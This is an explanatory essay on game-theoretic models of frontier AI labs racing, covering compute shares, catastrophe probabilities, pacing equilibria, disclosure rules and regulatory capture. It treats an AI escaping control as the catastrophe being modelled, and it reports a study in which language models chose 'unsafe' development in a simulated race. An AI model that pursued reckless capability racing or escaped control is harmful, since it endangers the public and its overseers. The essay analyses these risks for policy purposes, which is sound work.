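At full speed, each lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into research on stronger models, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Each lab chooses only its research share, which it then keeps constant. Safety stays at 5 percent, and customers get the rest. Halving the research share to 25 percent delays the finish only from 18 to 22.1 months, because four times as much computing power makes research only twice as fast, and because a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage than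 a faster one would.

As in the study of risk ceilings, slowing down gives safety research more time but also prolongs the danger. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been, and in Gan's main case this benefit outweighs the added danger. If safety research made no progress, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

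Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get *H*. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. At full speed, *H* is 1.39 and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If all three labs took one month longer, *H* would fall by about 0.083 and the chance would fall to about 73 percent.

The labs also compete for a prize. If there is no catastrophe, the winner takes half the industry's value, and all the labs, including the winner, split the other half equally. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third of the time.

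Now suppose one lab considers waiting another month on its own. It contributes a third of the danger, so *H* falls by only 0.028, which raises the expected value of the lab's stake by about 2.8 percent. Waiting also lowers that value by about the same amount, 0.25 percent because the money comes later and 2.5 percent because the lab is less likely to win the prize. The lab therefore has no reason to slow down. Its two rivals' stakes would also rise by 2.8 percent each, but the lab doesn't count their gains, so it takes account of only part of the harm its speed does.

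If a common rule makes all three labs wait, each lab's stake rises by about 8.3 percent. No lab falls behind the others, so each loses only 0.25 percent from the month's delay, and the gain is 33 times the loss.

### What the common rule achieves

Gan's common rule sets the research share that gives the three labs the highest joint payoff. That payoff excludes the public's losses in a catastrophe, so the rule reflects the labs' own interests.

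| Situation | Research share (%) | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Two labs race | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Four or five labs race | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |

By Gan's formulas, each lab's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as large under the common rule as under racing. It is still roughly twice as large if the rule can delay the labs by at most 12 months.

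Research does not halt in the model even when it gets only 0.06 percent of the lab's computing power. That power doubles every six months, so by month 69 the 0.06 percent is more than the lab's entire supply at the start. This assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate for almost six years while using hardly any of them for research. Customers would have to pay for nearly all of those chips.

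A rule that covers only safety research does much less to prevent catastrophe. If every lab must put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. If a common rule limits research, the chance is 5.8 percent with the usual safety share and 4.1 percent with the larger one. Because September's White House accord contains no limit on speed, Gan expects it not to slow the race.

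The 53.6 percent figure probably exaggerates how far real companies would evade a safety requirement. The labs in the model can get the extra computing power for research by leaving customers with none, because Gan leaves out customer revenue. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests closing this loophole by reserving 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety, which leaves 5 percent for research.

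A rule could also change the labs' incentives instead of their speed. If the prize didn't depend on who finished first, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent. If each lab had to count all the harm its research did to the others, but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall to 33 percent. A law that made labs pay for such harm wouldn't have the same effect, because a company can't pay damages after a catastrophe that has destroyed it.

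### When one lab slows down alone

Gan also calculates what happens when one lab cuts its research share and its two rivals respond as best they can.

| Restrained lab's research share (%) | Rivals' research share (%) | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows down (%) | Chance if all three do (%) | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 | 27 |
| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 | 28 |
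| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 | 30 |

The lab that cuts its share to 0.06 percent finishes about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff, by Gan's formulas, is about a fifth lower than if it had kept racing, and each rival's payoff more than doubles. A lab that cuts its share to 10 percent loses very little, because the lower danger almost makes up for its lower chance of winning. But its rivals' expected payoffs rise by about 40 percent, so even this mild restraint mostly benefits them.

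Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are more hopeful. In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the number of labs and the size of the prize. When one of *N* labs slows down slightly, the others follow if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would keep without it. Two labs always meet this condition, three need a prize more than three times what each keeps, and four need one more than eight times as large. Gan's main case has three labs and a prize exactly three times as large, so rivals don't react to a small cut. They do slow down after a large one, because it makes them more likely to win, which leaves them less to gain from more speed and more to lose in a catastrophe.

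A lab could also reduce the danger alone without giving up any of its lead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a single lab that keeps its research at full speed and takes extra computing power for safety from its customers, mostly early on. The customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If one of three equally dangerous labs did this and the others changed nothing, the overall chance would fall to about 69 percent. That lab alone would lose business, though its rivals would benefit equally from the added safety.

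### Publishing every finding

One way to slow the labs in Gan's model is to have them all immediately publish what they learn about building stronger models. Every lab then works from the same findings, so none can get ahead and the prize no longer rewards speed. Any lab's research brings forward the finishing date for all three, so a lab that finishes earlier also bears all the danger of the earlier date. Each lab therefore makes the same trade-off between danger and delay that the common rule reflects, and total research falls to the same level.

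A lab that publishes alone would give away its lead and learn nothing from its rivals, so even this solution probably needs a rule. Publication would also have to be immediate and complete, because a lab that can delay gets a head start, and one that can keep some research private has a reason to speed up that research. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings without publishing their own. Gan treats the danger as an AI that escapes control, but publication might also help people who want to misuse AI.

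The AI Futures Project applies similar reasoning to the computing power it wants to reserve for safety. Companies would have to publish the results of research done with that computing power, so a company that secretly used it to improve its models would bear the full expense of the research and share what it learned with all its competitors.

### How far to trust the numbers

The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies "for the sake of example". Gan assumed that the labs would put exactly 50 percent into research, then chose how strongly a head start affects the prize to produce that result. The model is therefore not evidence that competition for a prize drives real labs to race.

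This method fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value for the head start then makes a 50 percent share the labs' best choice. The same danger is concentrated in fewer months, so spending longer at each stage adds more of it. When Gan instead keeps the original value and shortens the period to nine months, the labs put 95 percent into research. The chance of catastrophe is 77 percent if they race and about 10 percent under a common rule, so the main conclusion still holds.

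The method also fails when the full-speed chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent. At 10 percent, a month's delay by all the labs is worth only 0.63 percent, and the labs would put more than half their computing power into research even if speed didn't affect the prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. The researchers weren't asked to assume a race at full speed, which should increase the danger, so their estimates aren't directly comparable. Still, someone who accepts them has little reason to rely on the 75 percent case.

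The labs in Gan's model are also identical and start level, so none of them has a lead. A real leader has to consider how a common rule would affect its lead.

### A leader with something to lose

Gan's formulas allow a rough estimate of a leading lab's expected payoff. Suppose one lab is a year ahead of two equal rivals and has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, and the whole industry is worth 100 if there is no catastrophe. The table shows the results, using Gan's dates and risks for evenly matched labs.

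| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Racing | Common rule that preserves the lead | Common rule that brings rivals level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 | 35 | 26 |
| 25% | 32 | 38 | 28 |

If the leader thinks a race carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, it should accept a common rule even if it loses its entire lead. If it thinks the chance is 25 percent, it should accept the rule only if its chance of winning the prize stays above about 41 percent, so it can give up more than half of its advantage but not all. A leader that wants safety may therefore still fight hard over details of the rule that help its rivals catch up.

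The table uses Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year, which is low for a company financed by investors who take large risks for large returns. At 20 percent a year, a month's delay lowers the present value of the payoff by about 1.7 percent, which roughly equals the benefit of a month's delay to racing labs in the 25 percent case. A company with that discount rate would see almost no benefit in slowing down, even if every competitor had to slow down too.

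Armstrong and colleagues find that when everyone can see the size of the lead, the top team's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. If the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the leader takes precautions of 0.4. The second team gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win. To win, it would have to cut its own precautions below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2, so it doesn't try.

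The leader's payoff in this example is 0.4. A rule that made both teams take full precautions would raise it to 1, because the leader would still be more capable and would win. But a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more takes full precautions anyway and gains nothing from the rule. Similarly, if Gan's model had only one lab, that lab would choose the common rule's pace without being required to. In both models, a dominant developer has a reason to be careful but no reason to accept outside enforcement.

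### Rivals the rule doesn't reach

A national law doesn't bind companies abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Most of these programmes are probably too small to threaten an American leader, but Chinese developers have been only months behind. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if American companies paused and Chinese ones did not, the danger might come instead from Chinese models, which would eventually overtake the American ones.

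Suppose, using Gan's figures, that two of the three labs follow the common rule, while the third is abroad, doubts the danger and keeps its research share at 50 percent. The chance of catastrophe is then about 39 percent, and the foreign lab has a 96 percent chance of winning the prize. Each restrained lab's expected payoff is still about 13 percent higher than in a full race, because it is more likely to survive and keep the part of the industry's value that doesn't depend on the prize. But if a foreign victory destroyed half of that part, each restrained lab's expected payoff would be about 40 percent lower than in the race. Whether a leader gains from a rule that binds only its own country may therefore depend on how much business it would have left after losing the prize.

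The AI Futures Project argues that an American rule would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This is plausible for companies that copy the leader, but they could still catch up by doing their own research. The group also suggests loosening the rule if China speeds up. That would protect American developers from falling behind, but it would let a foreign competitor weaken the rule.

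An agreement with China would be better for the leader if both sides kept it. Amodei proposes one, along with export controls to slow Chinese development. The Institute for Law & AI sees a conflict between the two, because China has little reason to limit its research if the United States plans to keep it short of chips permanently. The institute suggests that the United States restrict chips for now and offer to lift the restrictions in return for a shared slowdown, much as American and Soviet arms treaties allowed each side roughly equal forces. For an American leader, this resembles the rule that lets rivals catch up, which was worth accepting when the danger was 75 percent but not 25 percent.

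### If the danger is small or losing is worse

Some people reject the argument for a common rule because they think a catastrophe is unlikely. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. A company in that position loses by accepting a rule whose only benefit is safety, even if the rule binds everyone.

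Others accept that the danger is serious but think losing would be worse. Anthropic says in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies, not authoritarian governments, must lead in AI. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe has an enmity of 1. With a lead of 0.2, that leader takes precautions of only 0.2, half the level it would take with an enmity of 0.5. The model excludes enmity above 1, but a leader who thought a rival's victory would be worse than a catastrophe would presumably accept even more danger to avoid it.

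The argument that "they" will build powerful AI if "we" don't is incomplete because the payoffs depend on the chance of doom. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* shows this by letting readers enter their own estimates of that chance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, a leader that speeds up to protect its lead may end up with a more reckless rival and no larger lead.

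*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave them faster progress and more money immediately, but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Participants' early choices, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe development, so attitudes to risk did not fully explain it. Each participant's risk affected only that participant, so the experiment tests whether competition makes people reckless, but not whether they hold back when their recklessness could also ruin their opponent.

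A leading developer that fears defeat more than catastrophe can still gain from a common rule if the rule preserves its lead or binds its foreign rival just as strictly. Under a rule that does neither, the developer would risk defeat to avoid a catastrophe it fears less.

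## Restraint that holds without a binding rule

A developer needs a common rule less if its rivals would hold back without one. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back. The answer depends on how dangerous it is to outrun safety research and how soon each can see what the other is doing.

In the model, each company chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed *g* below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The danger depends only on the more advanced company, so the company that is behind can't reduce it by slowing down.

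A company's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when both advance.

### When both gain by slowing down

Suppose the hazard is always λ above the threshold, however far above it the companies are. The companies start level, exactly on the threshold, and each earns a profit of 1 a year. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year until disaster strikes. At a discount rate of *r*, this is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)) to each of them. If both instead pace themselves by advancing at speed *g*, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no danger, and this is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

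λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side is the danger they avoid, and the right side is the growth they give up. The discount rate cancels because it applies equally to both sides.

If safety advances at half the maximum speed and α − β is 0.4 a year, the hazard must be at least 0.2 a year for pacing to hold. That is a high threshold, equivalent to an 18 percent chance of disaster within the first year. At half that hazard, both companies would rather race, and a rule that made them pace would leave both worse off. The calculation counts only lost profits, though, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the public's losses.

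If safety research moves faster, companies will restrain themselves without a binding rule at a lower hazard. If safety advanced at 0.9 of the maximum speed, a hazard of 0.04 would be enough, because the companies would give up very little growth by keeping to the threshold.

### Three ranges of danger

Both companies can prefer pacing and still end up racing, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria that hold whatever position the companies are in. Under the racing strategy, a company always develops at full speed.

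Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may first extend its lead somewhat, but then it stops or slows to the speed of safety research until its rival draws level. If the two are then slightly above the threshold, they wait for safety research to catch up and then advance with it. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would take too long.

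The paper's main theorem divides a constant hazard into three ranges, with cutoffs at (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. The lower cutoff matches the payoff condition above. Below it, racing is an equilibrium, and companies level with each other on the threshold do not pace forever in any equilibrium of this kind. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the theorem uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

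If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the cutoffs for the hazard are 0.2 and 0.3. A leader that slows down alone gives up 0.3 a year in growth. If its rival slows down too, the leader gives up only 0.2, because the rival takes less of its business. So when the hazard is between 0.2 and 0.3, slowing down benefits the leader only if the rival does the same.

### Why a leader might wait

Suppose the hazard is 0.25 and the discount rate is 50 percent a year. (In the model, the rate must exceed α − β, which is 40 percent here.) The leader is on the threshold, and its rival is six months of full-speed work behind. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the rival catches up in a year.

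If the leader keeps racing, its expected payoff is worth 2.86 years of its current profit. If it waits and neither company races once the rival has caught up, the payoff is 3.06 years. If it waits and both then race, the payoff is 2.74 years, because the leader has given up its lead for one safe year. The leader therefore waits only if it expects the rival to stop racing once they are level. The rival has reason to catch up quickly, because the longer it takes, the less the leader gains by waiting.

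A longer lead also makes waiting less attractive, because in this model the leader has to give up its whole lead to get lasting safety. With these figures, a leader more than about 13 months ahead keeps racing, although it would slow down at any lead if the hazard were above 0.3. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a large lead makes the leader more careful because it can take precautions and still win.

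Each company could also openly threaten to race forever if the other stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, but it can't sustain pacing when both companies would do better by racing. They also find that patient companies can sometimes earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. So rivals that cooperate out of self-interest may still choose a more dangerous path than a regulator would.

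These results are more hopeful than those from Gan's model, in which three labs race at an average hazard of about 0.9 a year. Gan's labs choose their speed only once, so none can respond when another slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies respond immediately, and a leader can remove the danger entirely by keeping to the threshold. If three companies were of similar strength, no single company could do that.

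### Hidden models

A company can't respond to a rival's racing until it can see it. In another version of the model, each company builds AI systems in secret and deploys them after a fixed lag. The systems become visible to the rival, earn profits and create danger only once they are deployed. If the lag is a year and safety advances at half speed, a company that secretly races can build a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it won't catch up, so the first company earns more until disaster strikes.

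The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the figures above.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | None |
| 0.21 | 4 months |
| 0.22 | 9 months |
| 0.25 | 26 months |
| 0.3 or more | Any |

When pacing is only slightly better than racing, a few months of secrecy are enough to ruin it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release. A company could do this through an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that follows the research from inside the company.

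This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose model implies that disclosing capabilities can make a race more dangerous. But the teams in that model choose their precautions only once, so they can be frightened by what they learn about each other without being able to use it to enforce restraint. Real developers adjust their plans all the time, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

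The assumption that undeployed models are harmless is less realistic, because a developer may use a model in its own research long before releasing it. If such a model could cause a disaster, secret racing would be less attractive to the cheat, who would face the danger before earning anything from the model. But the rival would also face a danger it didn't know about.

### What a rule would add

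At a hazard of 0.25, two level companies each get 3.33 years of current profit from pacing and 2.86 from racing. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the companies may be stuck racing because each expects the other to race. A rule that set a starting date and a speed could change those expectations. Once both were pacing, neither would want to race if the other would notice soon enough. The rule would then need a much smaller penalty than in the prisoner's dilemma.

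A developer gains less from the rule if it expects restraint without it. Pacing is worth 0.48 more than racing, so if the companies would otherwise race with probability *q*, the rule is worth 0.48*q* before subtracting the burden of complying. If inspections and paperwork use up 5 percent of the value of pacing, or about 0.17, the developer gains from the rule only when *q* is above 35 percent.

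A rule could also shorten the time a company can benefit from cheating. At a hazard of 0.21, pacing can last if companies must disclose their models within three months, but not if they hide them for six. A disclosure law might therefore support restraint without limiting anyone's speed. It wouldn't guarantee restraint, because in the version with hidden models, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard. If two evenly matched companies each expect the other to race, neither can make itself safer by slowing down alone.

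The companies in the model also agree on where the safety threshold is. Real developers probably wouldn't, and each could claim that its own AI systems were still below it. A rule could set one threshold for everyone, whereas competitors that tried to agree on one privately might violate antitrust law.

### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

Companies might also voluntarily agree to face sanctions. A group of researchers has studied this using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever earns more instead of working out the best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents their basic model. Two players race for a prize, and an unsafe player works *s* times as fast as a safe one but has a probability *p* of losing everything.

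In a short race, the prize matters far more than profits along the way. If both players are unsafe, each gets half the prize *s* times as quickly but loses it with probability *p*. Both therefore do better by playing safe when *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, which means a risk above 33 percent if *s* is 1.5. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe player gets a quarter of the prize on average, while an unsafe player gets three quarters before allowing for speed and risk. With the same *s*, unsafe play therefore spreads unless the risk is above 78 percent.

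Between 33 and 78 percent, players end up acting unsafely, although they would all do better if everyone acted safely. The researchers report that this still holds when a setback also hurts the other player, but that in long races, where profits along the way matter more than the prize, players may instead be too cautious for their own good.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let the players promise each other in advance to be safe. The promise counts only if both make it. Players who refuse can take risks without punishment, but a partner or an outside institution can slow down those who promise and then cheat.

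When the risk is low, most players take risks and refuse to promise safety, which is also best for the group. At the lower end of the range where players need an incentive to act safely, the most successful players promise, keep their word and punish those who break theirs. They act safely only with others who have promised, much as Anthropic's newer commitments depend on what its rivals do. At higher risks, most players act safely without promising anything. Punishing all unsafe play, rather than only broken promises, can suppress risk-taking when the risk is low and everyone would gain from it.

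The sanction has to slow the cheat much more than it slows the punisher. In the main example, a punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to reduce the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If the punisher must instead give up 1, a safe player's entire speed, some players promise safety and then break their promise.

A company considering such a pledge should be cautious about these results. They describe 100 players who learn by copying each other, whereas there are only a few AI developers, and they may run only one race that matters. Developers also have no ordinary way to slow a rival by two thirds. Han and colleagues suggest damage to a cheat's public reputation as one sanction and legal contracts to enforce the promise. A contract strong enough to have this effect would itself be a binding rule, though companies could decline to sign it.

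### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a race of this kind on pairs of people, each playing a company. Of the 471 people recruited online in 2024 and 2025, 340 finished. In every round, a Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

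The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned 1 unit each in every round where both chose Safe, and 2 each where both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player earned 0.6. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

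These rules made restraint valuable but hard to keep up. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect 61 if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent, and 7 if it was 90 percent. But against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, that choice added a risk of only about 7 percent in a nine-round race.

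From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The researchers had planned to compare the two higher risks and found no significant difference between them. They added the 10-percent-risk group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60-percent-risk group. The higher rate of Unsafe choices at low risk may therefore partly reflect who took part.

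An opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a participant did next. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent chose Unsafe as after an opponent chose Safe. This supports the idea that rivals respond to each other, but such responses can spread recklessness as easily as enforce restraint.

The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, being further behind was associated with slightly lower odds of another. The effect after mutual Safe choices was barely significant, and no longer significant when the researchers left participants' first-round choices out of the analysis. They had not planned any of these comparisons, so the results are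 better treated as ideas to test in another experiment.

The stakes were also tiny, with bonuses capped at £5. Because the risk was private, the experiment did not test fear of a shared disaster, which is the motive for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. People might be more careful when their choices endanger everyone, or they might rely on others to be careful.

### Language models in the same race

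*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven language models and the human participants played the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

The models responded differently to danger and to each other. Gemini-3-Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it was for people's, but it hardly helped to predict GPT-5-nano's.

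Falling behind also affected the models differently. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was about 85 percent in any position. Instructions mattered far more than position, as telling a model to act as a very cautious or a very daring executive changed its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

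It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly on only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. A developer can learn little from these findings about whether a rival company will hold back.

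## Rules that cost competitors more than the leader

A developer that cannot count on its rivals to hold back has a reason to want a rule that slows them down. It could also want a rule that does nothing for safety, if the rule hurts its rivals more than it hurts the developer. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI suspect the companies of wanting rules of this second kind.

### How a firm can profit from its own regulation

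George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A rule that raises prices costs each customer a little and brings each firm a lot, so the firms work harder to influence it. Stigler expected established firms to want control over the entry of new competitors above all. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed U.S. airlines, had not let any new company into the main routes since its creation in 1938.

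Buchanan and Tullock, in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975), explained why polluters may prefer quotas to taxes. Suppose ten firms each sell 10 units at a price of 10, which just covers their costs. The government wants to cut output by a fifth because production pollutes, and customers will pay 12 a unit for the smaller quantity. A tax of 2 a unit would achieve the cut but take the whole price increase. A quota of 8 units per firm would let each firm keep the extra 2 a unit, for a profit of 16. The quota raises the firms' profits by restricting output, as an illegal cartel would. But the profit attracts new firms, so it lasts only if something keeps them out.

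Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a dominant firm can gain from an expense that both it and its rivals have to pay. When its rivals' costs rise, they sell less or charge more, which lets the dominant firm charge more too. It gains if its price rises by more than its own average cost does. A firm that raises its rivals' costs may profit from the start, even if they all survive, whereas selling below cost to ruin them requires losing money first.

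### One large firm and one small one

In an invented example, a large firm has 900 customers and a small one has 100, and each customer brings in 1 a year after the direct expense of serving them. The small firm has overheads of 80, so its profit is 20. A new rule requires each firm to spend the same fixed amount on compliance every year. If the small firm closes, 60 of its customers move to the large firm and the other 40 stop buying.

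| Compliance cost per firm | What the small firm does | Change in the large firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stays and earns 10 | −10 |
| 25 | Closes | +35 |
| 50 | Closes | +10 |
| 70 | Closes | −10 |

The large firm gains if the rule costs more than 20, the point at which the small firm leaves the market, and less than 60, the value of the new customers. It gains most when the rule costs just over 20. Higher prices can matter more than the extra customers. If the large firm could also charge each of its 960 customers 0.05 more once it had no competitor, it would earn another 48 and gain at any cost between 20 and 108.

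The gain shrinks when there are several large firms. If three of them shared the 60 customers equally, each would get 20. The small firm closes only when the cost is above 20, so none of the three would gain unless prices also rose. In frontier AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could all pay for tests and audits, so a fixed cost would not remove the competitors each of them worries about most. It could remove cheaper alternatives from smaller developers, which would help all three keep their prices up.

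### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018, is the best-studied recent example of a rule that may have helped large technology companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, the sites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15 percent for European visitors. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard index of concentration rose by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded by the end of the year, except among advertising suppliers, the group regulators watched most closely.

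Peukert and colleagues (2022) studied more than 110,000 websites over 18 months and found that Google's market share rose even though it lost business, because its competitors lost more. A supplier that loses 5 percent of its customers while the others lose 20 percent ends up with fewer customers but a larger share of the market. A rise in concentration therefore does not show that the leader became richer, which is what a company would want to know when deciding whether to support a rule.

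Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied the effect of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on mobile apps, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the regulation caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new apps in the following quarters. The study had no good comparison group, because the regulation covered nearly every app at once. A count of exits also gives an abandoned torch app the same weight as a serious competitor. The fall in new apps is more worrying, since nobody can tell in advance which would have become popular.

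### Toy makers who asked for tests, and banks that fought a cap

In 2007, toy companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. That September, the largest American toy makers asked the government, through their trade association, to make safety testing mandatory. They had a good reason besides hurting competitors. Parents could not tell safe toys from dangerous ones, so the recalls hurt even manufacturers that had recalled nothing. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) found that those manufacturers' Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys fell by about a quarter.

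In 2008, Congress passed a law requiring independent laboratories to test children's products. A $1,000 test adds one cent to the cost of each toy if a company makes 100,000 of them, and $10 if it makes 100. Mattel, whose recalls had helped prompt the law, got permission in 2009 to use its own laboratories. Small makers protested, and in 2011 Congress allowed easier testing for companies with at most $1 million in revenue, on products they made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer. Large companies could therefore have gained both by reassuring parents and by seeing smaller competitors struggle, and we can't tell from their support for the law which gain they wanted.

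Some regulation instead hurts the largest firms. The Durbin amendment, a 2010 American law, capped the fees that banks collect from shops when customers pay by debit card, but only for banks with at least $10 billion in assets. Large banks fought it. According to Federal Reserve figures, their average fee fell by about half, to 24 cents a payment, in the last quarter of 2011, while exempt banks still collected about 43 cents. Associations of small banks had predicted that the exemption would not protect their members, because shops would steer customers towards cheaper cards, but they were mostly wrong about the fees, at least at first.

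### The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups. Amodei's latest proposals include audits, outside evaluators and a limit on speed. VandeHei and Allen reported on 2 December 2026 that Sacks called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell one family of models, and said they could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

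Rules that require an assessment of every model, including customised ones, could cost a software company more than an AI lab. If each assessment cost $10,000, a lab with one model would pay $10,000 and a software company with 200 customised models would pay $2 million. But Amodei's proposals are about frontier models, so this objection to them depends on whether a law would stay within that limit.

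Sacks has also warned that models would have to queue for approval like drivers at a licensing office, or "DMV" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*). A queue can hurt a newcomer even if the test is free. A startup with a year's funding would spend a quarter of it during a three-month wait, while an established lab would go on selling its existing models. Kahn replies that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them more heavily than the federal government regulates AI labs, although he grants that chains comply more easily. But opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model, so thousands of restaurants can survive rules that might keep a sixth or seventh developer out of the AI market.

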